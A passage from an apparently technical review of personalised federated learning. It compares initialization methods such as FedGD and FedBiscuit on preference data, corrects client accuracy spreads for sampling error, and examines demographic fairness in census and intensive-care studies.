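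With three experts, FedGD put each of the two large groups in its own cluster and combined the two small ones. Sampling these clusters equally still draws two thirds of the clients from those who prefer simple answers, compared with three quarters under ordinary sampling. This small correction to the imbalance seems unlikely to explain by itself a 31-point gain in accuracy over FedAvg at 200 rounds, so the steadier mix of clients, or luck in a single training run, probably contributed too.

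FedGD sends each selected client only one model per round, but each regrouping requires every client to download and test all the experts. Forty hospitals could do this about ten times during training, but phones that rarely connect could not.

### Means and spreads after 400 rounds

For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues ran every federated method for 400 rounds. They added a dataset of real preferences from 34 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets. Soft-FL is a variant of FedBiscuit that starts each client from a weighted blend of the group models.

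| Start | Equal groups, 10 steps | Unequal groups, 10 steps | Unequal groups, 80 steps | Real annotators, 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federated training | 49.95 (7.26) | 51.30 (7.44) | 58.70 (7.07) | 54.59 (7.66) |
| Pooled data | 53.70 (7.15) | 56.90 (10.89) | 62.60 (7.93) | 61.00 (6.69) |
| True groups | 92.15 (3.88) | 91.70 (3.63) | 91.60 (3.67) | – |
| FedAvg | 92.45 (3.76) | 90.55 (5.20) | 93.80 (3.40) | 63.00 (9.10) |
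| FedBiscuit | 66.90 (6.18) | 77.85 (9.85) | 80.80 (8.46) | 57.06 (5.77) |
| Soft-FL | 62.40 (7.51) | 75.95 (9.81) | 86.20 (7.41) | 57.00 (9.07) |
| FedGD | 94.55 (3.58) | 92.35 (4.02) | 93.75 (3.89) | 64.41 (6.79) |

On the synthetic data, FedGD was slightly ahead of FedAvg after ten fine-tuning steps. After 80 steps the two were nearly equal, so equal sampling mainly helps clients that can fine-tune for only a few steps. FedGD's final model also trained for only 200 rounds, because finding the groups took the other 200.

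Of these methods, FedBiscuit is the closest to a personalised initialization that a real federation could use, because it has to discover the groups itself. With unequal groups, its clients averaged 77.85% accuracy after ten steps, almost 13 points lower than with FedAvg, and their accuracies were nearly twice as spread out.

FedBiscuit is not a clean test of personalised initialization because it was designed for another purpose. Wu, Liu and colleagues train several reward models, whose votes on which answers are better guide the training of a single language model. They assign a nearly equal number of clients to each reward model so that every one gets enough training. With client groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5, and four models for ten clients each, at least half of the clients must share a model with clients from another group.

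Forced equal sizes cannot be the main problem, though. FedBiscuit did even worse with four equal groups, where the correct grouping was possible. A more likely reason is its cautious averaging. After each round, a group's model becomes

$$\theta_k^{\text{new}}=\Big(1-\sum_{c} p_c\Big)\theta_k^{\text{old}}+\sum_{c} p_c\,\theta_{k,c}$$

where the sums cover the group's clients in that round, $\theta_{k,c}$ is the model that client $c$ returns, and $p_c$ is the client's share of all the data. With 40 equal clients, each share is 0.025. Five clients spread over four groups move each model only about 3% of the way towards the returned models, whereas FedAvg replaces the old model completely. FedBiscuit's low accuracy may therefore reflect slow training as much as any weakness of group-specific starts. The true-group starts, which do not have this problem, scored about as well as FedAvg.

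On the real annotators, FedBiscuit had the smallest standard deviation in accuracy of all the methods, so it would be the fairest by that measure alone. This looks like levelling down, because its mean accuracy was 7 points below FedGD's and fine-tuning had lowered that mean from 59.12% to 57.06%.

Splitting clients among four FedBiscuit models instead of two raised accuracy from 73.50% to 80.80% on the unequal synthetic groups but lowered it from 58.94% to 57.06% on the real annotators' data. Splitting clients is more useful when their preferences conflict, and these annotators show little sign of conflict.

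The way the data were collected explains why. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which produced the dataset, describes how researchers trained the annotators, gave them feedback on disagreements and kept those who agreed with the researchers often enough. Annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, whereas two equally large camps with opposite tastes would agree only about half the time. After a single reward model beat grouped ones in most of their summarisation tests, Wu, Liu and colleagues also judged that differences in preference were not critical in this dataset.

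The real data therefore provide little evidence about clients with opposite preferences. The best initialization in the table reached 64%, which leaves much room for improvement. If all annotators shared one standard and differed only through independent random errors, 72% agreement would mean their labels matched the standard about 83% of the time.

Larger models came closer. FedGD reached 72.35% and FedAvg 71.47% with Gemma-2B, and 70.29% and 68.53% with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. FedGD was ahead with all three models, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. But each mean has a sampling error of about 1.1 points, because the 34 clients have 50 test pairs each, or 1,700 pairs.

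### How much of the spread is sampling error

Even if a model were equally good for all clients, their measured accuracies would differ because each client has only 50 test pairs. For a client with true accuracy $a$ and $n$ test pairs, the standard error is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. With 50 pairs, this is about 7 percentage points at 60% accuracy and 3.6 at 93%. A more accurate method will therefore tend to look fairer by this measure even if the real differences between clients are the same.

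Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed how to correct for this when comparing demographic groups, and the same formula applies to clients. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so the true variance can be estimated by subtraction:

$$\text{true variance}\approx\text{observed variance}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}$$

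Here $K$ is the number of clients, and negative results are set to zero. Lum and colleagues applied a correction of this kind in a test on census data and found that apparent differences in a model's true positive rate between age groups and between racial groups were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

The next table shows the formula applied to the results after 400 rounds, with each method's mean accuracy in place of the individual clients' accuracies. All figures are standard deviations in percentage points.

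| Data | Start | Observed spread | Expected from sampling alone | Estimated real spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal groups, 10 steps | Pooled data | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Unequal groups, 10 steps | True groups | 3.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Unequal groups, 10 steps | FedAvg | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Unequal groups, 10 steps | FedBiscuit | 9.9 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Unequal groups, 10 steps | Soft-FL | 9.8 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
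| Unequal groups, 10 steps | FedGD | 4.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Real annotators, 240 steps | Pooled data | 6.7 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Real annotators, 240 steps | FedAvg | 9.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Real annotators, 240 steps | FedBiscuit | 5.8 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Real annotators, 240 steps | Soft-FL | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| Real annotators, 240 steps | FedGD | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

The estimates are rough, since even with 40 equally well-served clients the observed spread would usually fall within about a fifth of the expected one, and with 34 clients within about a quarter. With unequal groups, the spreads under pooled data, FedBiscuit and Soft-FL are far outside this range, so some of their clients really were served worse than others. FedAvg's spread is only just outside it, and after 80 steps its spread of 3.4 points matches what sampling alone would produce. The spreads under FedGD and the true-group starts are within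 the range.

When the groups are equal in size, none of the spreads after ten steps is clearly larger than sampling alone would produce, so the small differences between FedAvg, FedGD and the true-group starts in that column are not evidence that any of them is fairer.

The correction also changes how the real annotators' results look. FedBiscuit's spread is smaller than sampling alone would be expected to produce, and FedGD's is almost equal to that amount. Neither method shows detectable differences between clients, so FedBiscuit's smaller spread doesn't show that it is fairer. FedGD's mean is also 7 points higher than FedBiscuit's. The comparison between FedBiscuit and FedAvg is less clear, because FedAvg's mean is 6 points higher but its clients seem to differ by more than chance. The clients FedAvg serves worst may therefore have done no better than under FedBiscuit.

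The formula corrects only for the choice of test pairs. All the figures come from a single training run, and a second run could produce different groups, a different shared model and different worst-served clients. Holding out 600 test pairs per client would reduce the sampling error to 2 points at 60% accuracy. The annotators have more than 4,000 pairs each on average, although a few may have little more than 100.

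## Whether fairness between clients carries over to demographic groups

A federation can serve all its clients equally well and still treat men and women differently within each client. Suppose two hospitals use a model to flag patients who need intensive care. Each hospital has 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each need intensive care.

| Hospital | Men flagged, of 50 who need care | Men flagged, of 50 who don't | Women flagged, of 50 who need care | Women flagged, of 50 who don't | Accuracy |
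|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 85% |
| B | 35 | 5 | 45 | 5 | 85% |

The variance between the hospitals is zero and Jain's index is 1. But hospital A misses 30% of the women who need care and 10% of the men, and hospital B does the reverse.

Three measures of such gaps are common. In their definitions, $\hat y=1$ means a positive prediction, such as a flag, $y=1$ means a positive true label, and $a$ and $b$ are the two groups.

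- **Statistical parity** compares how often the groups get a positive prediction: $|P(\hat y=1\mid a)-P(\hat y=1\mid b)|$. Hospital A flags 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 10 points.
- **Equality of opportunity** compares true positive rates, which are the shares of people with a positive label that the model identifies: $|P(\hat y=1\mid a,y=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid b,y=1)|$. The rates at hospital A are 90% and 70%, a gap of 20 points.
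- **Equalized odds** also compares false positive rates and takes the larger of the two gaps. The false positive rates are 10% for both sexes, so the gap is again 20 points.

Statistical parity does not use the true labels. If 20% of older patients and 5% of younger ones die, a perfect predictor of death has a parity gap of 15 points, while a model that guesses at random has none.

The result also depends on whether the gap between groups is measured within each client (local group fairness) or over all clients' data together (global group fairness). Across the two hospitals, the model identifies 80 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women who need care, so the global gap is zero, although both local gaps are 20 points. *FedFACT* (2025), which presents a method for controlling both kinds of gap, notes that they can differ when clients' data differ.

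A demographic gap can also come entirely from a gap between clients. Suppose hospital C identifies 90% of patients who need care and hospital D identifies 60%, with no difference between the sexes at either. If nine tenths of the men who need care go to C and nine tenths of the women go to D, the rates over both hospitals are 87% for men and 63% for women. Closing the gap between the hospitals would then close the gap between the sexes. *Fairis* (2026), which concerns attacks on fairness in collaborative training, points out that demographic groups are often concentrated in particular clients when data are strongly non-IID, but need not be. Client fairness carries over to demographic groups only to the extent that the groups are concentrated in this way.

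### Census data with states as clients

Yang and colleagues tested whether personalisation narrows gaps between demographic groups within each client when training doesn't target those gaps. In the 2025 version of their paper, the clients are the 50 US states and Puerto Rico, and the data are census records. A small neural network predicts whether a person has a job or, in a second task, whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The main measure is the statistical parity gap within each client, averaged over clients.

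They compared five methods that they class as personalised with FedAvg and with clients training alone. IFCA, FL+HC and CFL-Cosine group clients into clusters. FL+HC runs FedAvg first and then groups clients whose locally trained models are close together, and CFL-Cosine splits clients in two by the direction of their updates. MAML-FL fine-tunes from a shared start by taking extra local steps from the global model. FedProx penalises local models for moving away from the global one.

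| Task | Groups | Federated methods compared with training alone | Clustering compared with FedAvg | MAML-FL compared with FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | White and non-White | Fairer | Slightly less fair | Fairer |
| Employment | Men and women | Fairer | Fairer | Fairer |
| Income | Men and women | Less fair | Slightly fairer | Slightly fairer |

FedProx was less fair than FedAvg on the first task and fairer on the other two.

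Yang and colleagues give two causes, the first of which they call statistical. In most states, employed non-White people make up about 10% of the records, against about 35% for employed White people. A state that trains alone has too few examples to predict well for the smaller group, and joint training supplies more. Clustering loses some of that benefit because each cluster model learns from fewer states. MAML-FL keeps it because the global model learns from every state before fine-tuning begins. The toy model with ten clients showed the same trade-off, with small clusters producing noisy initializations, but here the scarce data come from a minority group within the clients.

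The second cause, called computational, applies when the groups have similar data. In the employment data, men and women have similar distributions, so changes that make a state's model more accurate tend to help both sexes, and the gap shrinks as accuracy rises.

On the income task, accuracy and fairness conflict because the shares of high earners differ between men and women, and a model that predicts income better will reproduce more of that difference. All the federated methods were more accurate than clients training alone but had larger gaps between men and women. Yang and colleagues suggest that personalisation still improved slightly on FedAvg because it avoided fitting a global model too closely to the low earners, who are the majority.

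The experiments do not test these explanations separately. They also used different training settings for different methods. FedAvg and MAML-FL used a learning rate of 0.001 and ten passes over the local data per round, whereas the clustering methods used 0.05 and one pass. The gaps for the clustering methods may therefore reflect these settings as well as the clusters. The fairest comparison, between FedAvg and MAML-FL, favours fine-tuning from a shared start on all three tasks but provides no evidence about tailored starts.

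Yang and colleagues split Adult, an older census dataset with 41,762 White and 7,080 non-White people, into five clients with different racial mixes. IFCA put the three clients with more White people in one cluster and the two with more non-White people in the other, even though clients chose their clusters by loss alone. Choosing an initialization by how well it fits can therefore sort clients by race unintentionally. The results resembled those for race in the employment task.

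Personalisation also narrowed gaps in equality of opportunity on the census data. It helped less with equalized odds, which requires two rates to match.

### When clustering narrows the average gap

Proposition 1 of the same paper gives conditions under which cluster models have a smaller average gap in true positive rates than one global model. Each person has a single score, and the model predicts positive for everyone whose score is at or above a threshold $\theta$. There are two clusters of clients, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and clients in the same cluster are identical. The threshold that gives the fewest errors is lower in $\alpha$ than in $\beta$, and the global model's single threshold lies between them.

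Let $f_a$ and $f_b$ be the distributions of scores among people with a positive label in the advantaged group $a$ and the disadvantaged group $b$. The gap and its rate of change are

$$\Delta(\theta)=\int_\theta^\infty\big(f_a(x)-f_b(x)\big)\,dx,\qquad \Delta'(\theta)=f_b(\theta)-f_a(\theta)$$

Group $b$'s scores tend to be lower than group $a$'s. At a low threshold, more of $b$'s members than $a$'s are near the cut-off, so raising it excludes members of $b$ faster and widens the gap between the groups. The global model raises the threshold in cluster $\alpha$, which widens the gap, and lowers it in cluster $\beta$, which narrows the gap. Cluster models therefore help on average only if narrowing the gap in $\alpha$ outweighs widening it in $\beta$.

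The proposition therefore requires $\alpha$ to contain a large enough share of the clients. It also requires each score distribution to have a single peak, $b$'s peaks to be no higher than $a$'s, and at least half of each group in $\alpha$ to have a positive label.

One pair of clusters from the paper's simulations shows the effect. In cluster $\alpha$, people with a positive label score 7 on average in group $a$ and 6 in group $b$, and people with a negative label score 4 and 3. All four averages are three points higher in cluster $\beta$. Scores follow a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 1, and the groups, labels and clusters are equal in size. The table gives gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points.

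| Model | Gap in cluster α | Gap in cluster β | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster thresholds, 5 and 8 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Global threshold, 6.5 | 38.3 | 0.6 | 19.4 |

Cluster models reduce the average gap by about 6 points but raise the gap in $\beta$ from almost nothing to 13.6 points. If only a tenth of the clients belonged to $\alpha$, the global threshold would be close to 8 and the global model would be slightly fairer, with an average gap of 12.9 points.

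Whether cluster models harm $\beta$ depends on the fairness measure. The global threshold is so low for $\beta$ that the global model identifies almost everyone with a positive label, but it also gives a positive prediction to 69% of group $a$'s negatives and 31% of group $b$'s. This gives the global model an equalized odds gap of 38.3 points in $\beta$, and by this measure cluster models improve fairness in both clusters.

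The guarantee is also limited, because the formula for the required share of clients can give 100%, in which case nothing is guaranteed. In another simulation, cluster models had a smaller average gap than the global model when half the clients were in $\alpha$ (10.0 points against 10.9), but a larger one when three quarters were (8.2 against 5.0). In one case where most people in both clusters had negative labels, the global model had the smaller gap, at 14.9 points against 21.1. A second proposition covers statistical parity, the measure used in the main census results, but it has stricter conditions and applies to only one cluster.

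### Choosing a start for fairness as well as fit

IFCA can narrow demographic gaps only by accident, because clients choose a start by its loss. Yang and colleagues changed the choice. In their method, Fair-FCA, client $i$ picks the cluster

$$c(i)=\arg\min_k\;\gamma F_i(\Theta_k)+(1-\gamma)\Psi_i(\Theta_k)$$

where $F_i(\Theta_k)$ is the loss of cluster model $k$ on the client's data and $\Psi_i(\Theta_k)$ is that model's demographic gap on the same data. The rest of the round is unchanged. With $\gamma=1$ the method is IFCA, and with $\gamma=0$ only the gap counts.

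Suppose one cluster model has a loss of 0.40 on a client's data and a gap of 0.12, while another has a loss of 0.45 and a gap of 0.04. At $\gamma=0.8$ the client picks the first model, which scores 0.344 against the second's 0.368. At $\gamma=0.5$ it picks the second, which scores 0.245 against the first's 0.260.

Fair-FCA can group clients whose data differ. In a test with eight simulated clients, six had similar data and two did not. IFCA separated the six from the two. With $\gamma=0$, Fair-FCA instead grouped the two with four of the six, because the two demographic groups had identical data within each client in that cluster.

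The next table compares the two methods on the census data. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the accuracies are those of the models chosen for equality of opportunity.

| Task and groups | Statistical parity gap: IFCA | Statistical parity gap: Fair-FCA | Equality of opportunity gap: IFCA | Equality of opportunity gap: Fair-FCA | Accuracy: IFCA | Accuracy: Fair-FCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
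| Employment, sex | 3.67 | 3.59 | 4.70 | 4.63 | 82.29 | 82.24 |
| Employment, race | 7.26 | 7.22 | 7.32 | 6.53 | 82.29 | 82.26 |
| Income, sex | 8.36 | 8.23 | 4.77 | 4.77 | 74.81 | 74.69 |
| Income, race | 10.12 | 10.11 | 11.00 | 10.86 | 74.81 | 74.66 |

Fair-FCA never had the larger gap, and its accuracy was at most 0.15 points lower. The racial gap in true positive rates for employment fell by 0.8 points, but no other gap fell by more than 0.2. A client can only choose among the available models, so its choice has little effect on the gap if all the models have similar gaps.

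The effect was larger when clients differed more. On synthetic data, on Adult, and on income data that Yang and colleagues altered to exaggerate the differences between some states, Fair-FCA with $\gamma=0$ did about as well as two methods that correct for unfairness directly, and sometimes better. The danger of such a low $\gamma$ is that a cluster model that made the same prediction for everyone would have no gap, so every client would select it.

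As in IFCA, a client's choice of initialization also determines which models the server averages together, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of initialization.

### Predicting deaths in intensive care

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Impact of Personalization on Fairness in Federated Learning for Healthcare*, tested Ditto, which ties each client's personal model to the global one. Their results concern personalisation in general, not personalised initialization. They used data from the first 24 or 48 hours of an intensive-care stay to predict whether the patient would die in hospital.

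In the first dataset, eICU, the clients are the 42 US hospitals with more than 100 deaths each. The second, MIMIC-IV, comes from a single medical centre, so Wang and colleagues divided its patients among 20 artificial clients with a Dirichlet split. The table gives the average equalized-odds gap within clients, in percentage points. For race, which has more than two categories, this is the largest gap between any two. The age groups are patients over 63 and everyone else.

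| Data | Hours | Groups | Trained alone | FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | 24 | Race | 69.4 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| eICU | 24 | Sex | 18.9 | 11.9 | 11.6 |
| eICU | 24 | Age | 26.7 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| eICU | 48 | Race | 50.1 | 12.4 | 16.9 |
| eICU | 48 | Sex | 19.8 | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| eICU | 48 | Age | 23.4 | 11.7 | 14.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 24 | Race | 54.7 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| MIMIC-IV | 24 | Sex | 11.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
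| MIMIC-IV | 24 | Age | 13.5 | 10.9 | 12.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 48 | Race | 54.5 | 44.2 | 52.5 |
| MIMIC-IV | 48 | Sex | 11.2 | 10.8 | 7.9 |
| MIMIC-IV | 48 | Age | 15.1 | 11.0 | 12.6 |

Ditto was fairer than training alone in 11 of the 12 comparisons but less fair than FedAvg in 10. Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Ditto's and FedAvg's gaps in the 24-hour predictions. The 12 comparisons are also not independent, because the same models produce the figures for race, sex and age. Still, nothing in the table suggests that personalisation narrows demographic gaps more than a shared model does.

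Wang and colleagues suggest that Ditto's personal model has some of the local model's bias because it is a compromise between the local and global models. The figures fit this explanation, since Ditto's gap lies between those of the local and global models in nine rows. At the most biased hospital, the local model also relied on race much more than the global and personal models did.

Small samples probably inflate all of these gaps. Hospitals set aside 15% of their patients for testing, so the smallest ones had about 15 deaths in the test set. If those were split evenly between the sexes, a model with a 50% chance of catching each death, regardless of sex, would still show an average gap of about 20 points. Splitting 15 deaths among several racial categories inflates the gap further, as does picking the largest gap between any two categories. However, a model that rarely predicts death will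 have small gaps because all its rates are low, and readers cannot tell from the reported gaps whether this happened.

### More biased hospitals gain and less biased ones lose

Average results again obscure differences between hospitals. Wang and colleagues found that hospitals with large gaps between demographic groups when training alone became fairer under Ditto, while some with small gaps became less fair. With FedAvg as the baseline, personal and global models were about equally fair at most hospitals. More biased hospitals still tended to become fairer and less biased ones less fair, but the relationship was weak.

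Part of this pattern would appear even if personalisation did nothing. A hospital's gain is its gap before personalisation minus its gap after, so a hospital whose first measured gap is too high by chance will seem biased at first and then seem to improve. The reverse happens when the first measured gap is too low. Researchers could remove this effect by using one set of patients to rank the hospitals by bias and another to measure their gains.

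The spread of bias between clients may also contribute. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, showed that a few clients' bias against under-represented groups can spread through the global model to every client. In their experiments, this made the federated model more biased than one trained on pooled data. The biased clients encoded their bias in a small number of parameters, and the model increasingly depended on attributes such as sex and race. Any client that fine-tunes such a model starts from those parameters, so a shared initialization can pass on bias as well as knowledge. Personalisation may then add to the bias; *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) warns that personalising large pre-trained models on skewed local data can amplify it.

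### When each client belongs to one group

The clearest result in favour of personalisation comes from a case where clients and demographic groups coincide. *Advancing Personalized Federated Learning* (Galli, Jung and colleagues, 2023) adapts IFCA so that clients add random noise to their updates before sending them. The noise makes similar models hard to tell apart but leaves models from different clusters distinguishable. The server then groups the noisy updates by similarity.

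In one test by Galli and colleagues, 1,736 clients held upright handwritten characters and 382 held rotated ones. The task was to tell even labels from odd ones, but "even" was positive for the upright group and negative for the rotated group. They also reversed the labels between groups in a synthetic test with 800 majority and 200 minority clients. Training two models instead of one reduced the gaps between the groups on all three measures, at every level of noise.

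Putting the groups in separate clients removes the conflict between their labels. It also means that each client contains only one group, so the demographic gap is a gap between clients. The experiment shows that personalisation can fix a gap between clients, but not whether it can fix one within a client, such as a gap between men and women treated at the same hospital.

Noise made results less fair, more clearly on the synthetic data, and Galli and colleagues suggest that it drowns out the smaller group. Small clusters also have a privacy problem. *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning* (2025) reports that under IFCA, minority groups with little training data are especially exposed to attacks that work out whether a particular record was in the training set. Giving a minority its own model can therefore make predictions fairer while leaving its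 members more exposed to these attacks.

### When a client needs its own constraint

The direct way to control a demographic gap is to include it in training, usually by adding a penalty for the gap to the loss. In a federation, the effect depends on whether the penalty applies to the gap pooled over all clients or to the gap at each client. The pooled gap for hospitals A and B is zero, so a penalty on it would have no effect, whereas a penalty at each hospital would act on a gap of 20 points.

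*pFedFair* (2025) takes the second approach and lets each client set its own fairness penalty for its personal model. It compares personalisation with and without this penalty, and shows that a shared model trained to be fair can fail a client whose majority group differs from the other clients'. The shared model is fair for the federation's overall mix of people, which may differ from that client's.

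Clients may also disagree about which gap to correct. Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025), in *Benefits of the Federation?*, used the same census tasks with 20 states as clients. They removed records so that ten states were biased mainly by sex and ten mainly by marital status. They then trained shared models with three fairness methods, each correcting for one of the two attributes:

- FedMinMax gives priority to the demographic group with the highest loss.
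- PUFFLE adds a penalty for the gap to each client's local training.
- Reweighing gives more weight to combinations of group and label that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated.

States with a large gap on the corrected attribute gained most. When the federation corrected for the other attribute, a state's main gap was often larger than under a local model with no fairness correction. However, correcting for marital status often reduced both gaps more than correcting for sex did. Corbucci and colleagues suspect this depends on how the two attributes are related in the data.

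A local model that also corrects for unfairness is a stricter comparison, and for most states it left a smaller gap than the federation did. More states gained accuracy from the federation than gained fairness. Each state had up to 20,000 training records, so the result may not apply to small clients.

Corbucci and colleagues also grouped the states by the attribute they needed to correct and trained one model per group. On the income data, this narrowed the gaps for both attributes but slightly reduced accuracy. On the employment data, it helped the states correcting for sex but not those correcting for marital status. The grouping requires clients to know their own biases and reveal them, which some may be unwilling to do. Each group gets its own model and its own fairness aim, and the experiment does not vary the starting model separately.

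These studies suggest that personalisation alone is enough for fairness between demographic groups in two situations, where a more accurate model for each client is also a fairer one. The first is when each client or cluster consists mostly of one group, as in the experiments of Galli and colleagues. The second is when every client has plenty of data on each group and the groups' data are similar, as with men and women in the employment task.

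An explicit constraint is needed when accuracy conflicts with the chosen fairness measure. In the income task, for example, better predictions reproduce the difference between men's and women's incomes, so no starting model will bring statistical parity without making the predictions worse. A constraint is also needed when the labels reflect past discrimination, because a model that fits them better will repeat it. Even without a conflict, an institution that must keep its gap below a limit cannot rely on personalisation, which narrowed gaps at some hospitals and widened them at others.

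A client can enforce such a constraint only if it has enough data to measure the gap. Estimating a gap in true positive rates to within a standard error of 5 points takes about 130 people with a positive label in each group if the rates are near 80%. With ten such people in each group, the standard error is 18 points, and a penalty would mostly correct for chance differences. Small clients are therefore better off with a shared model trained on data from similar clients under a fairness constraint, while large clients can add their own constraint when they fine-tune.
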